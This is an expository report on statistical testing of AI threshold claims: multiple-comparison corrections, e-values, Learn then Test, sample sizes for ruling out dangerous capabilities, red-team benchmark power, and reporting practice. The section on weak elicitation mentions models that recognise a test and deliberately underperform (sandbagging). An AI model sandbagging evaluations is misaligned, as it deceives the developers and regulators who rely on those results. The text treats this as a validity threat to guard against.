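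Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so trying many of them raises the best score less than trying independent models would. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions can need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate. Nobody outside the company can measure that correlation, so Yang and Chen report a range of answers rather than one.

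### Fresh runs and held-out data

Selection does no harm if the data for the test played no part in it. A company can do this in three steps:

1. Try as many prompts as it likes, in any order, and choose one.
2. Fix the prompt, model version, grader, threshold, significance level and number of confirmation runs.
3. Do the confirmation runs and apply the t-test to those scores only.

The test needs no correction, however many prompts the company tried, because the new runs are independent of the choice. If the company tests two finalists on new runs, it has to correct for two comparisons.

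Testing only the best prompt on new runs can also detect a smaller lead over the threshold than correcting for multiple comparisons, with the same total number of runs. Suppose the company has ten prompts and 50 runs available. If it runs each prompt five times and uses Bonferroni, a prompt's average must be 2.06 standard deviations above the threshold to pass. If it runs each prompt twice and then does 30 new runs of the best one, that prompt's average on the new runs must be only 0.31 standard deviations above the threshold. Two runs each may be too few to find the best prompt, but a slightly worse one that clearly exceeds the threshold is often good enough.

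The new data must differ from the old in whatever way could have made the configuration score well by luck. If the company chose its prompt on 100 messages, the winner may suit those messages unusually well, and retesting it on them will repeat that luck. The company then needs *held-out* messages, which it has never used for tuning. These work for only one test, because if the prompt fails and the company rewords it after seeing the result, they have become tuning data and the next test needs new ones.

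Statisticians have also developed intervals that account for the selection without new data. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the choice, so that the highest scorer is likely but not certain to win. This leaves some information in the scores for the later estimate and gives shorter intervals than existing approaches. Such methods are useful when the data can't be collected again, but a developer who can run the system again should do that instead.

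### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sometimes a team needs to watch results as they arrive, for example because each run is expensive. An *e-value* makes this safe. It is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the hospital requires an accuracy above 0.80, and the program sorts one new message at a time. The team starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each correct answer and by 0.6 after each wrong one. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.80, the capital stays the same on average, because 0.80 × 1.1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 1. If the accuracy is lower, the capital shrinks on average.

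Under the null hypothesis the capital averages at most 1, so the chance that it is 20 or more at any given point is at most 5%. In 1939 Jean Ville proved the stronger result that the chance of the capital ever reaching 20, however long the series runs, is also at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every message and declare success as soon as the capital reaches 20. They can also stop, add more messages later and carry on from the same capital.

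For example, after 134 messages with 118 correct, the capital is 1.1¹¹⁸ × 0.6¹⁶ = 21.6, and the program passes. An exact binomial test planned for 134 messages would give a p-value of 0.010 for the same result, so the e-value test requires stronger evidence in exchange for letting the tester stop at any time.

These multipliers suit a true accuracy of 0.88, at which the program needs about 135 messages on average. If the true accuracy is 0.84, the capital tends to shrink even though the program exceeds the requirement. The team can adjust its bets as it goes, as long as each bet depends only on earlier messages.

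E-values are less useful with a handful of runs. For scores between 0 and 1, the team can multiply its capital by 1 + λ × (score − 0.80) after each run, with λ no higher than 1.25 so that the capital never becomes negative. Five runs that average 0.83 then raise it to at most 1.2, far below 20. This method doesn't assume that scores vary little between runs, so it can't take advantage of a small spread. E-values that correspond to the t-test do use the observed spread, but they assume normally distributed scores.

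Such tests suit self-improving agents, since an agent may score a candidate change repeatedly before accepting it. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal of this kind, PACE.

### Learn then Test

A company often wants to know which of its configurations are acceptable, so that it can choose among them on cost or speed. *Learn then Test*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2021, gives such a list with a guarantee. It works with a *risk*, the average loss on new cases, where each case has a loss between 0 and 1. The steps are:

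1. Train the model and write down the candidate configurations.
2. Set a limit on the risk and an error probability δ.
3. On separate *calibration* data, compute a p-value for each configuration, with "its risk exceeds the limit" as the null hypothesis.
4. Apply a method that controls the family-wise error rate at δ, such as Bonferroni or Holm.
5. Return every configuration whose null hypothesis the method rejects.

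With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration in the returned set meets the limit. A configuration that doesn't meet it can enter the set only through a false positive, and the chance of any false positive is at most δ. The company can therefore choose any member of the set, even by looking at the calibration data again. If no configuration passes, the set is empty and the company has nothing it can safely use.

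Suppose the hospital's program estimates how likely each message is to be urgent, and flags it if the estimate is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off saves nurses' time but misses more urgent messages. The hospital tolerates missing at most 10% of urgent messages, with δ = 0.05. The company tries five cut-offs on 400 new urgent messages. For each cut-off, it calculates the p-value as the chance of that few misses or fewer if the true miss rate were 10%.

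| Cut-off | Urgent messages missed | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 (3.8%) | below 0.0001 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.2 | 20 (5.0%) | 0.0002 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.3 | 24 (6.0%) | 0.0031 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.4 | 29 (7.3%) | 0.036 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | 34 (8.5%) | 0.18 | fails | fails | fails |

A company that took the highest cut-off with an observed rate under 10% would choose 0.5 on weak evidence. Bonferroni and Holm both return the first three cut-offs. The last column uses *fixed sequence testing*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also recommend. The company orders the cut-offs from safest to least safe before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. It can include a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the earliest bad one, which happens at most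 5% of the time. This method returns four cut-offs, so the hospital can use 0.4.

The method also works when the risk does not rise steadily with a setting, as with a list of unrelated prompts. For losses that aren't simply right or wrong, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a p-value that combines Hoeffding's and Bentkus's bounds and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For 24 misses it gives 0.0084 instead of the exact 0.0031, a modest increase given that it covers any loss between 0 and 1.

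If there are several risks, a configuration's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual risks, as in the company's grid of prompts and metrics. The guarantee depends on the calibration messages being independent and resembling future ones. If the hospital's messages change in flu season, the guarantee no longer applies.

A later paper, *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025), reduces the data that the method needs. It replaces the p-values with e-values and updates them after each round, so testers can run more tests on promising configurations and stop early. The adaptive method chose prompts and control policies as well as the original did, with a fraction of the testing rounds.

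Farzaneh and Simeone (2025) arrange the settings in a graph, using what developers already know about which are likely to be more reliable, and test them in an order that follows the graph. They control the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. The selection procedure in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, described earlier, also follows the pattern of Learn then Test.

### A performance floor for new policies

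Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh combined a held-out test with a threshold in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, also from 2015. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. A company has records from its current policy and wants a better one, but trying a bad policy on real customers would be expensive.

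Their algorithm splits the records into two parts. It searches the first part for a promising new policy, then uses the second to test whether that policy's true performance exceeds a floor set by the user. If the one-sided lower confidence bound on that performance is above the floor, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company keeps the old policy. If the bound is valid, the chance of returning a policy below the floor is at most δ.

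The records come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. Suppose the old policy showed one advertisement to 25% of visitors and the new one would show it to 75%. Each record of that advertisement counts 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times, and each record of the alternative counts 0.25 / 0.75, or a third. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would perform. When a policy makes a series of decisions, the weights multiply, so a few records can largely determine the average and the lower bound can be far below it.

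Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the bound. The first assumes only that the distribution has a known range, and it needs the most data. The other two, a one-tailed t-test and a bootstrap, need much less data but are only approximately valid. Large positive weights give the distribution a long tail of high values, which usually makes the t-test more conservative than its nominal level.

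The floor can be the old policy's own performance, or slightly below it if the company accepts a small loss in exchange for a better chance of finding an improvement. The guarantee covers one candidate per test. If the company keeps searching the first part for new policies and tests up to ten of them on the same second part until one passes, the false positive rate can again reach 40%, unless it corrects for the ten tests.

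## How should the test run when a system must stay below a threshold?

Some thresholds are upper limits. Suppose the hospital also wants the program to draft replies to patients, and requires that fewer than 1% of them contain dangerous advice. Doctors review 100 drafts and find two dangerous ones. If the company tests whether the true rate exceeds 1%, the exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.26, so there is no significant evidence that the program exceeds the limit. This doesn't show that the program meets the limit, because the result is also compatible with a true rate of 6%.

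This test is also easier to pass when the company collects less data. With 100 drafts, at least four must be dangerous to show an excess at the 5% level. A program with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass 86% of the time. With only ten drafts, it would pass 98% of the time.

The company should therefore swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes "the true rate is 1% or higher", and the company has to reject it to clear the program. A false positive now means clearing a program that breaks the limit, and the chance of this error is at most 5%. The company can't clear the program with too little data, since ten drafts with no dangerous ones give a p-value of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The earlier t-test of the share-price forecaster's error also ran in this direction.

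### How many clean trials are enough?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use this one-sided test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) for claims that a model can't do something dangerous. A success means that the model does the dangerous thing. They ask when a developer can conclude, from k successes in n independent trials, that the true success rate is below a limit p₀.

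The calculation is simplest with no successes. A model whose true rate is exactly p₀ gets through n trials without one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The developer can therefore reject the null hypothesis at level α if

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

With a limit of 1% and a significance level of 5%, n is 299, because the p-value after 298 clean trials is 0.05004, just too high. At this level, n is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

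A rule that allows no successes will also fail many good programs. The company can allow one or two successes if it plans for more trials. Each plan in the table has at most a 5% chance of clearing a program whose true success rate is 1%.

| Dangerous drafts allowed | Drafts to review | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
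| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The company has to choose one row in advance. If it plans for 299 drafts, finds one dangerous draft, and then continues to 473, a program whose true rate is 1% passes 7.6% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Even fifty trials without a success show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5.8%.

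Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for this case. Their abstract doesn't tie the corrections to a particular claim, but whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. A developer that will release a model only if it lacks all five tested capabilities is making an all-or-none claim, so each test can use the full 5% level. If the developer publishes a list of absent capabilities and readers may rely on any single entry, the Bonferroni correction is appropriate. With five capabilities, it raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 299 to 459.

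The Simes test uses the same levels as Benjamini–Hochberg, but it rejects only the hypothesis that every null hypothesis is true. In the reversed setting, rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the model lacks at least one of the capabilities, which does not justify releasing it. Other procedures build on Simes's test to identify individual capabilities, so they are suitable for listing the ones the model lacks.

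An all-or-none claim also needs more trials because a model with low true rates can still fail on one capability by chance. If the results are independent, a model with a true rate of 0.1% for each of five capabilities has only a 22% chance of recording no successes in 299 trials of each. With 628 trials per capability and up to two successes allowed on each, it has an 88% chance of passing.

### Stopping early

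Each trial may take up an expert's time, so developers would like to stop once the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

The test compares two rates, which for the hospital's program could be the 1% limit and the 0.1% that the company believes it has achieved. The company starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 = 1.0091 after each safe draft and by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 after each dangerous one. It declares the rate below 1% if the ratio reaches 20, and gives up if it falls to 1/20. At a true rate of 1%, the ratio stays the same on average, so it is a betting capital of the kind used for e-values, and the chance of wrongly clearing the program is at most 5%.

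With no dangerous drafts, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 drafts, slightly more than the 299 in the fixed plan. The advantage is that one dangerous draft doesn't end the test, but adds about 254 to the number of safe drafts needed. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test clears the program about 98% of the time after an average of about 420 drafts, while a fixed plan with similar power needs 628. If the true rate is 5%, the test usually ends after about 40 drafts, because the second dangerous one pushes the ratio below 1/20.

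*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) proves that, when the two error probabilities are equal and the noise is normally distributed, a sequential test needs on average between 25% and 64% of the samples that a fixed-size test needs. This ratio falls as the error probabilities become smaller, and it is about 49% when they are 5%. Safety tests that require small error probabilities therefore gain the most from sequential testing.

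The 5% guarantee depends on which two rates the test compares. If the company compared 2% with 0.5%, the guarantee would hold at 2%, but a program with a true rate of 1.5% could pass more than 5% of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, makes the same point about Wald's test and recommends setting both rates more conservatively than the acceptable limit.

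### Which harm rates can a benchmark certify?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The table shows how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful output, and so look safe, on benchmarks of different sizes.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
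|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Seven of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed to test for a 1% rate, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A developer can still report an upper bound on the harm rate in every case. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%.

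The 5% level is a convention, and Kaur replaces it with a calculation from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that the harm rate is either p or half of p, and that the company considers only the lower rate acceptable. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

For p = 1% and 520 prompts, this is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of almost 14. For p = 0.1% it is 0.77, and the odds barely change. (With p = 1%, even one harmful output in 520 favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five and the lower one between two and three.)

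A developer minimises expected loss by releasing the model only if the odds of the higher rate are at most 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Jiang and Yang's rule for factories follows the same logic. If the odds are even before the test and L is 100, a clean result has to reduce them a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone could feasibly run, so with even starting odds and this value of L, a clean benchmark cannot certify rates much below one in 10,000, and developers need other evidence for rarer harms.

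This approach has the advantage of making the developer state L, but the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the starting odds. A developer who thinks there is only a 10% chance of the higher rate needs 478 prompts at 1% instead of 915, and developers have an incentive to be optimistic about their own models. The 299-trial rule does not require the developer to estimate these odds.

These figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the formula for grouped items gives 520 prompts an effective sample size of about 274, which is too few for the 1% limit.

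Kaur also found the unit of analysis unclear in published results. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal, a rate with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the rate that matters to users is the rate per response. That rate can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

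### Equivalence tests and lenient corrections

Measuring a model's dangerous help often means comparing two groups of people. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose experiments on *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that people gain from a model beyond what conventional tools give them. Suppose novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, some with the model and some without, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. The developers decide beforehand that a gain of 0.10 would matter. The table shows two such studies, both with an observed gain of 0.02.

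| People per group | Standard error | One-tailed p-value for "the model helps" | 95% upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Neither study finds a significant gain, but only the larger one shows that the gain is below 0.10. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers with a non-significant result to run an *equivalence test* instead of reporting "no significant difference". The usual version is two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is below the margin and the other to show that it is above minus the margin. Both must succeed, so each can use the 5% level. A safety claim needs only the test against the upper margin, because it would still hold if the model made the novices worse.

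One proposal is to measure uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Under this proposal, an infinite ratio is a sign of a new capability that deserves the most scrutiny. But a single success among 50 people with the model, and none among 50 without it, has a one-tailed p-value of 0.5, so one lucky participant can trigger that scrutiny.

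*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision-support systems before deployment, uses a similar test and, like Epstein's rule, allows an "inconclusive" outcome. It applies Holm's method to its eight criteria, but this correction is unnecessary if approval requires a system to meet all eight.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to relax corrections for multiple comparisons when they test for uplift. Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend 95% power at the 5% level and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. Their concern is justified, because with ten outcomes, Bonferroni lowers the level to 0.005, and a one-tailed test that had 95% power at 0.05 then misses a real danger about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

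A lenient significance level also leads to more false alarms. If a harmless model goes through ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a company that gets false alarms this often will learn to ignore them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a level of 0.005 for novel causal claims and warns about small studies, marginal results and analyses that researchers choose after seeing the data. Researchers can use this stricter level and keep 95% power if they recruit about 65% more participants.

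Otherwise, the choice of significance level should depend on which hypothesis is the null. A lenient level is reasonable in a test that looks for danger, because it makes an alarm more likely. In the reversed test, it makes it easier to clear a dangerous model. A level of 0.10 instead of 0.05 reduces the number of clean trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 230, while a level of 0.005 raises it to 528. Developers who claim that a model is safe shouldn't get the lenient level, and Vaccaro and colleagues' argument doesn't support giving it to them.

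### How developers and regulators treat results near a threshold

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list capabilities too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Several developers have in effect adopted the reversed burden of proof. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

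OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra does reach the Critical level and that the company strengthened its protections.

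"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the reversed test does. But these thresholds are described in words. OpenAI's definition gives no success rate and no number of systems beyond "many", so nobody outside the company can calculate how many failed attempts would have been enough to rule the level out.

Developers also decide that a model is below a threshold by judgement and comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research, because its abilities were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and it was not close to replacing the company's own researchers. Such comparisons take little effort, but they carry over any error in the assessment of the earlier model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its risk judgements to "increased uncertainty"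 after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. That was sensible, although the uncertainty came from events outside the scores, so a confidence interval would not have captured it.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this judgment and noted that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow to repeat, which limits how many trials can support a claim.

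UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts the argument that a system isn't capable enough to be dangerous when its capabilities are low, but holds that confidence in this argument should fall as results approach the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly states that developers may err towards testing too many models in depth near a threshold, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra assessment. The report also advises caution about negative results, which may come from a flawed experiment or from statistical noise in a small sample. It describes current practice and sets no requirements. It states that assessments "may include" error margins or confidence intervals, and recommends no significance level.

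The EU has more formal rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must compare each risk with acceptance criteria that they set themselves. They must also add a safety margin to allow for several sources of uncertainty, including evaluations that fail to bring out everything a model can do. The code lists large enough samples, statistical significance and power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but gives no numbers for them.

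The code counts a new model as similarly safe to an earlier, accepted one if, among other conditions, the new model's scores on certain benchmarks are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". A developer could take this to mean "not significantly higher". On a benchmark with 100 questions, a rise from 60% to 70% has a one-tailed p-value of about 0.07, so the new model would pass under that reading. The word "negligible" and the code's requirement for a sufficiently wide safety margin are both evidence against this reading. The rule would be unambiguous if it required an upper bound on the increase to be below a margin fixed in advance.

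### Weak elicitation and unrepresentative tasks

The biggest uncertainty in these claims comes from *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, rather than from sampling error. The 299 clean trials bound the model's success rate only with these testers, prompts and tools. If a determined attacker succeeds ten times as often as the testers do, an upper bound of 1% for the testers corresponds to 10% for the attacker. A model that refuses every request will pass any number of trials, though it may still be able to do the task once someone has removed its refusals. Some models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

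*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a model's successes as a lower bound on its capabilities, since other people might get it to do more than its developers did. The EU code requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions with fewer refusals, allowing for later improvements in elicitation techniques, and treating results as valid only for a limited time.

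Kaur shows how to include elicitation in the calculation. Testers can run their procedure on a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability, and record how often the procedure succeeds. Suppose each campaign of expert probing starts afresh and succeeds 90% of the time on the control. If the target model had the capability to the same degree, two campaigns would both fail only 1% of the time. If the procedure succeeds on the control only 30% of the time, testers need nine failed campaigns to bring this probability below 5%. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

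The success rate on harmless models matters too. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 85% of the time on acceptable ones, a failure is little help in distinguishing between them. Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports success rates on positive controls, although many build such models. The control also can't show whether the target is sandbagging. If the target hides its ability and the control doesn't, the rate measured on the control is too high for the target.

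Unrepresentative tasks cause a similar problem. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of textual similarity, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Since these were ordinary queries, the result doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. But without an assumption that connects test prompts to real ones, a clean benchmark result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, also ICML 2026) studies when results on some of a family of tasks can guarantee anything about the rest. It finds that the number of tests needed to certify a model across several environments depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

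Unrepresentative tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Sampling error could not explain this result, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use the model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. More benchmark questions would not have settled that, so researchers ran a randomised trial with novices in a laboratory.

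## How are such results reported now, and what would serve readers better?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure includes papers that reported just error bars, so the share that ran a test is probably lower.

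Significance tests are more common in some older fields. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and related methods, and 52 of them ran one. The share without a test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. They attribute the drop to a 2006 guide by Janez Demšar, a software package that implemented its procedure, and reviewers who came to expect it.

Of the 71 studies, 27 corrected for multiple comparisons. Another 19 ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, although they compared the new method with a median of six competitors. Six independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 26% of the time when no real differences exist. Only 24 of the studies reported standard deviations, so in most tables a reader can't tell whether the best score differs from the next one by more than the variation between runs.

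In 35 of the 71 studies, the researchers chose the new method's settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. This share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021, even as testing became more common. Of the 69 studies that introduce a new method, 68 rank it first overall. The exception is also the only study that registered its protocol in advance.

Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, cites two older counts of significance testing. Dror and colleagues found in 2018 that 63 of 180 language processing papers checked statistical significance, and that only 36 used a correct test. Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the yearly share with a significance test never exceeded 65% and fell sharply after 2016.

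*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, November 2026) audited baselines by using language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, which trains systems on networks such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly better result in an earlier paper. Many new systems therefore beat a threshold that was too low.

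Ritzert's 67.1% is itself a count of papers with at least one significant difference, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Ritzert ran a Welch test at the 5% level on each pair of results, assumed four runs where a paper gave no number, and counted any difference as significant if neither paper reported a spread. If a paper has 20 baseline results, each compared with one equally good result from elsewhere, and the tests are independent, the paper has about a 40% chance of being flagged by luck alone. Comparing each baseline with the best of several earlier results raises that chance. Some of the matched results may also come from different evaluation protocols. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 38.5% of cases, the better value closed at least half of the distance between the baseline's reported score and the best known result.

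*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a grid of results in the usual way. It tests five models on 80 programming problems in each of five obscure programming languages. Its two main tables give only a percentage in each cell, and the first puts the best result for each language in bold, however small the lead. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 leads O4-mini by 8.8% to 7.5%, which is seven problems to six. The 95% Wilson interval for seven out of 80 is 4.3% to 17.0%. The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on such small gaps, because the top models solve all 80 problems in Python and at most 11% in any of the obscure languages.

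### The average and its interval against the threshold

Plotting each average with its interval and a line at the threshold would be a simple improvement. The rival program averaged 0.826 over five runs, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.792 to 0.860. On such a plot, its average would be above the line at 0.80, but its interval would cross the line. Readers could then see that the true average may be slightly below the requirement or well above it, which they cannot tell from the p-value of 0.049.

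Authors have to label the bar, because the same five scores can produce very different ones.

| What the bar shows | Range | Position relative to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 0.814 to 0.838 | Well above |
| Two standard errors each way | 0.802 to 0.850 | Just above |
| One standard deviation each way | 0.799 to 0.853 | Just crosses |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.792 to 0.860 | Crosses |

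Papers often report the mean plus or minus two standard errors as a 95% interval. With five runs, that interval contains the true average only 88% of the time, because the critical value of t for 95% coverage is 2.78.

Multiple comparisons are still a problem when results are reported as intervals. If a company plots its 20-cell grid with ordinary 95% intervals, the cells are independent, and every true average is exactly at its threshold, at least one interval will lie entirely above its threshold 40% of the time. Readers will notice that interval first. If the company wants readers to be able to single out any interval and rely on it, it has to draw wider ones.

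A paper can also name in advance the comparisons that matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) lists the tests that form its primary family, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them, and labels everything else exploratory, with raw p-values. Readers can then see which results the correction covers, but it doesn't cover the 95% intervals printed beside the estimates, so someone who scans those for "significant" effects is still making uncorrected comparisons.

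### Every run, and an excess in useful units

With ten runs or fewer, authors can print every score, such as the rival program's 0.79, 0.81, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.86. Readers can then recompute the t-test, run a sign-flip test, or calculate a confidence bound at another level. If a training procedure usually scores 0.82 but collapsed to 0.62 in some of the reported runs, a plot of the individual runs also shows the collapse, while an error bar around the average would only look wide.

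The dots alone can mislead too, because they don't show how uncertain the average is. Four of the rival's five runs lie above 0.80, but if each run were equally likely to land on either side of that line, at least four of five would land above it 19% of the time.

Readers also need to know whether the excess is large enough to matter. Suppose the hospital decided beforehand to change suppliers only for a program that exceeds 0.80 by at least 0.01. The rival's observed excess is 0.026, or 26 more correctly sorted messages per thousand. The one-sided 95% lower bound on that excess is 0.0002, or two more per ten thousand. Testing against 0.81 instead of 0.80 gives a p-value of 0.13, so the data don't establish an excess of at least 0.01.

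The program that averaged 0.802 over 200 runs has a 95% interval of about 0.800 to 0.804, so the hospital can conclude that the program exceeds the threshold, but by too little to be worth paying for.

Some papers express the excess in standard deviations. For the rival this is 0.026 / 0.027 = 0.96, a large effect by a common convention. The effect size is a poor guide for a buyer because it depends on the spread between runs. If the developers halved the spread by lowering the temperature, the effect size would double even if the system sorted no more messages correctly. A buyer would learn more from the excess in correctly sorted messages per thousand.

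*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computing students, compares two ways to report the same job-scheduling experiment. The weak version states only that a new scheduler cuts average delay by 60%. The strong version reports 30 seeds at each of four loads, a reduction that rises from 63% at light load to 92% at heavy load, and a type of workload on which the advantage shrinks. Krishnamachari also advises choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the secondary metrics whether or not they favor the method. Reporting the conditions under which a system does badly is especially important for threshold claims, because a buyer may use the system under those conditions.

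### Profiles and bootstrap intervals over many tasks

Researchers who train agents on dozens of games usually have only a few runs per game. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the results of such experiments with performance profiles and stratified bootstrap confidence intervals.

A performance profile shows, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that score above τ. For M tasks with N runs each, it is

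(1 / MN) × (number of runs with a score above τ).

The rival program was run five times on one task, and its profile is 100% at τ = 0.78, 80% at 0.80, 40% at 0.83 and zero at 0.86. Combining many tasks in one profile requires first putting their scores on a common scale. If one system's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every threshold. If the curves cross, one system may have both more good runs and more very bad ones, which a single average would not show.

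The height of the profile at the threshold estimates the share of runs above it, while a t-test concerns the average. The procedure that collapses one time in ten has a true average of 0.80, so it doesn't exceed the threshold, but 90% of its runs do. A company that will train the program once and deploy the result may care more about the 90%. However, five runs are too few to estimate this share precisely. When four of five runs are above the threshold, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share is 34%.

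The stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a summary over all tasks by resampling the runs within each task separately. Every task stays in every resample, so the interval accounts for variation between runs on these tasks but not for how results would change on new tasks.

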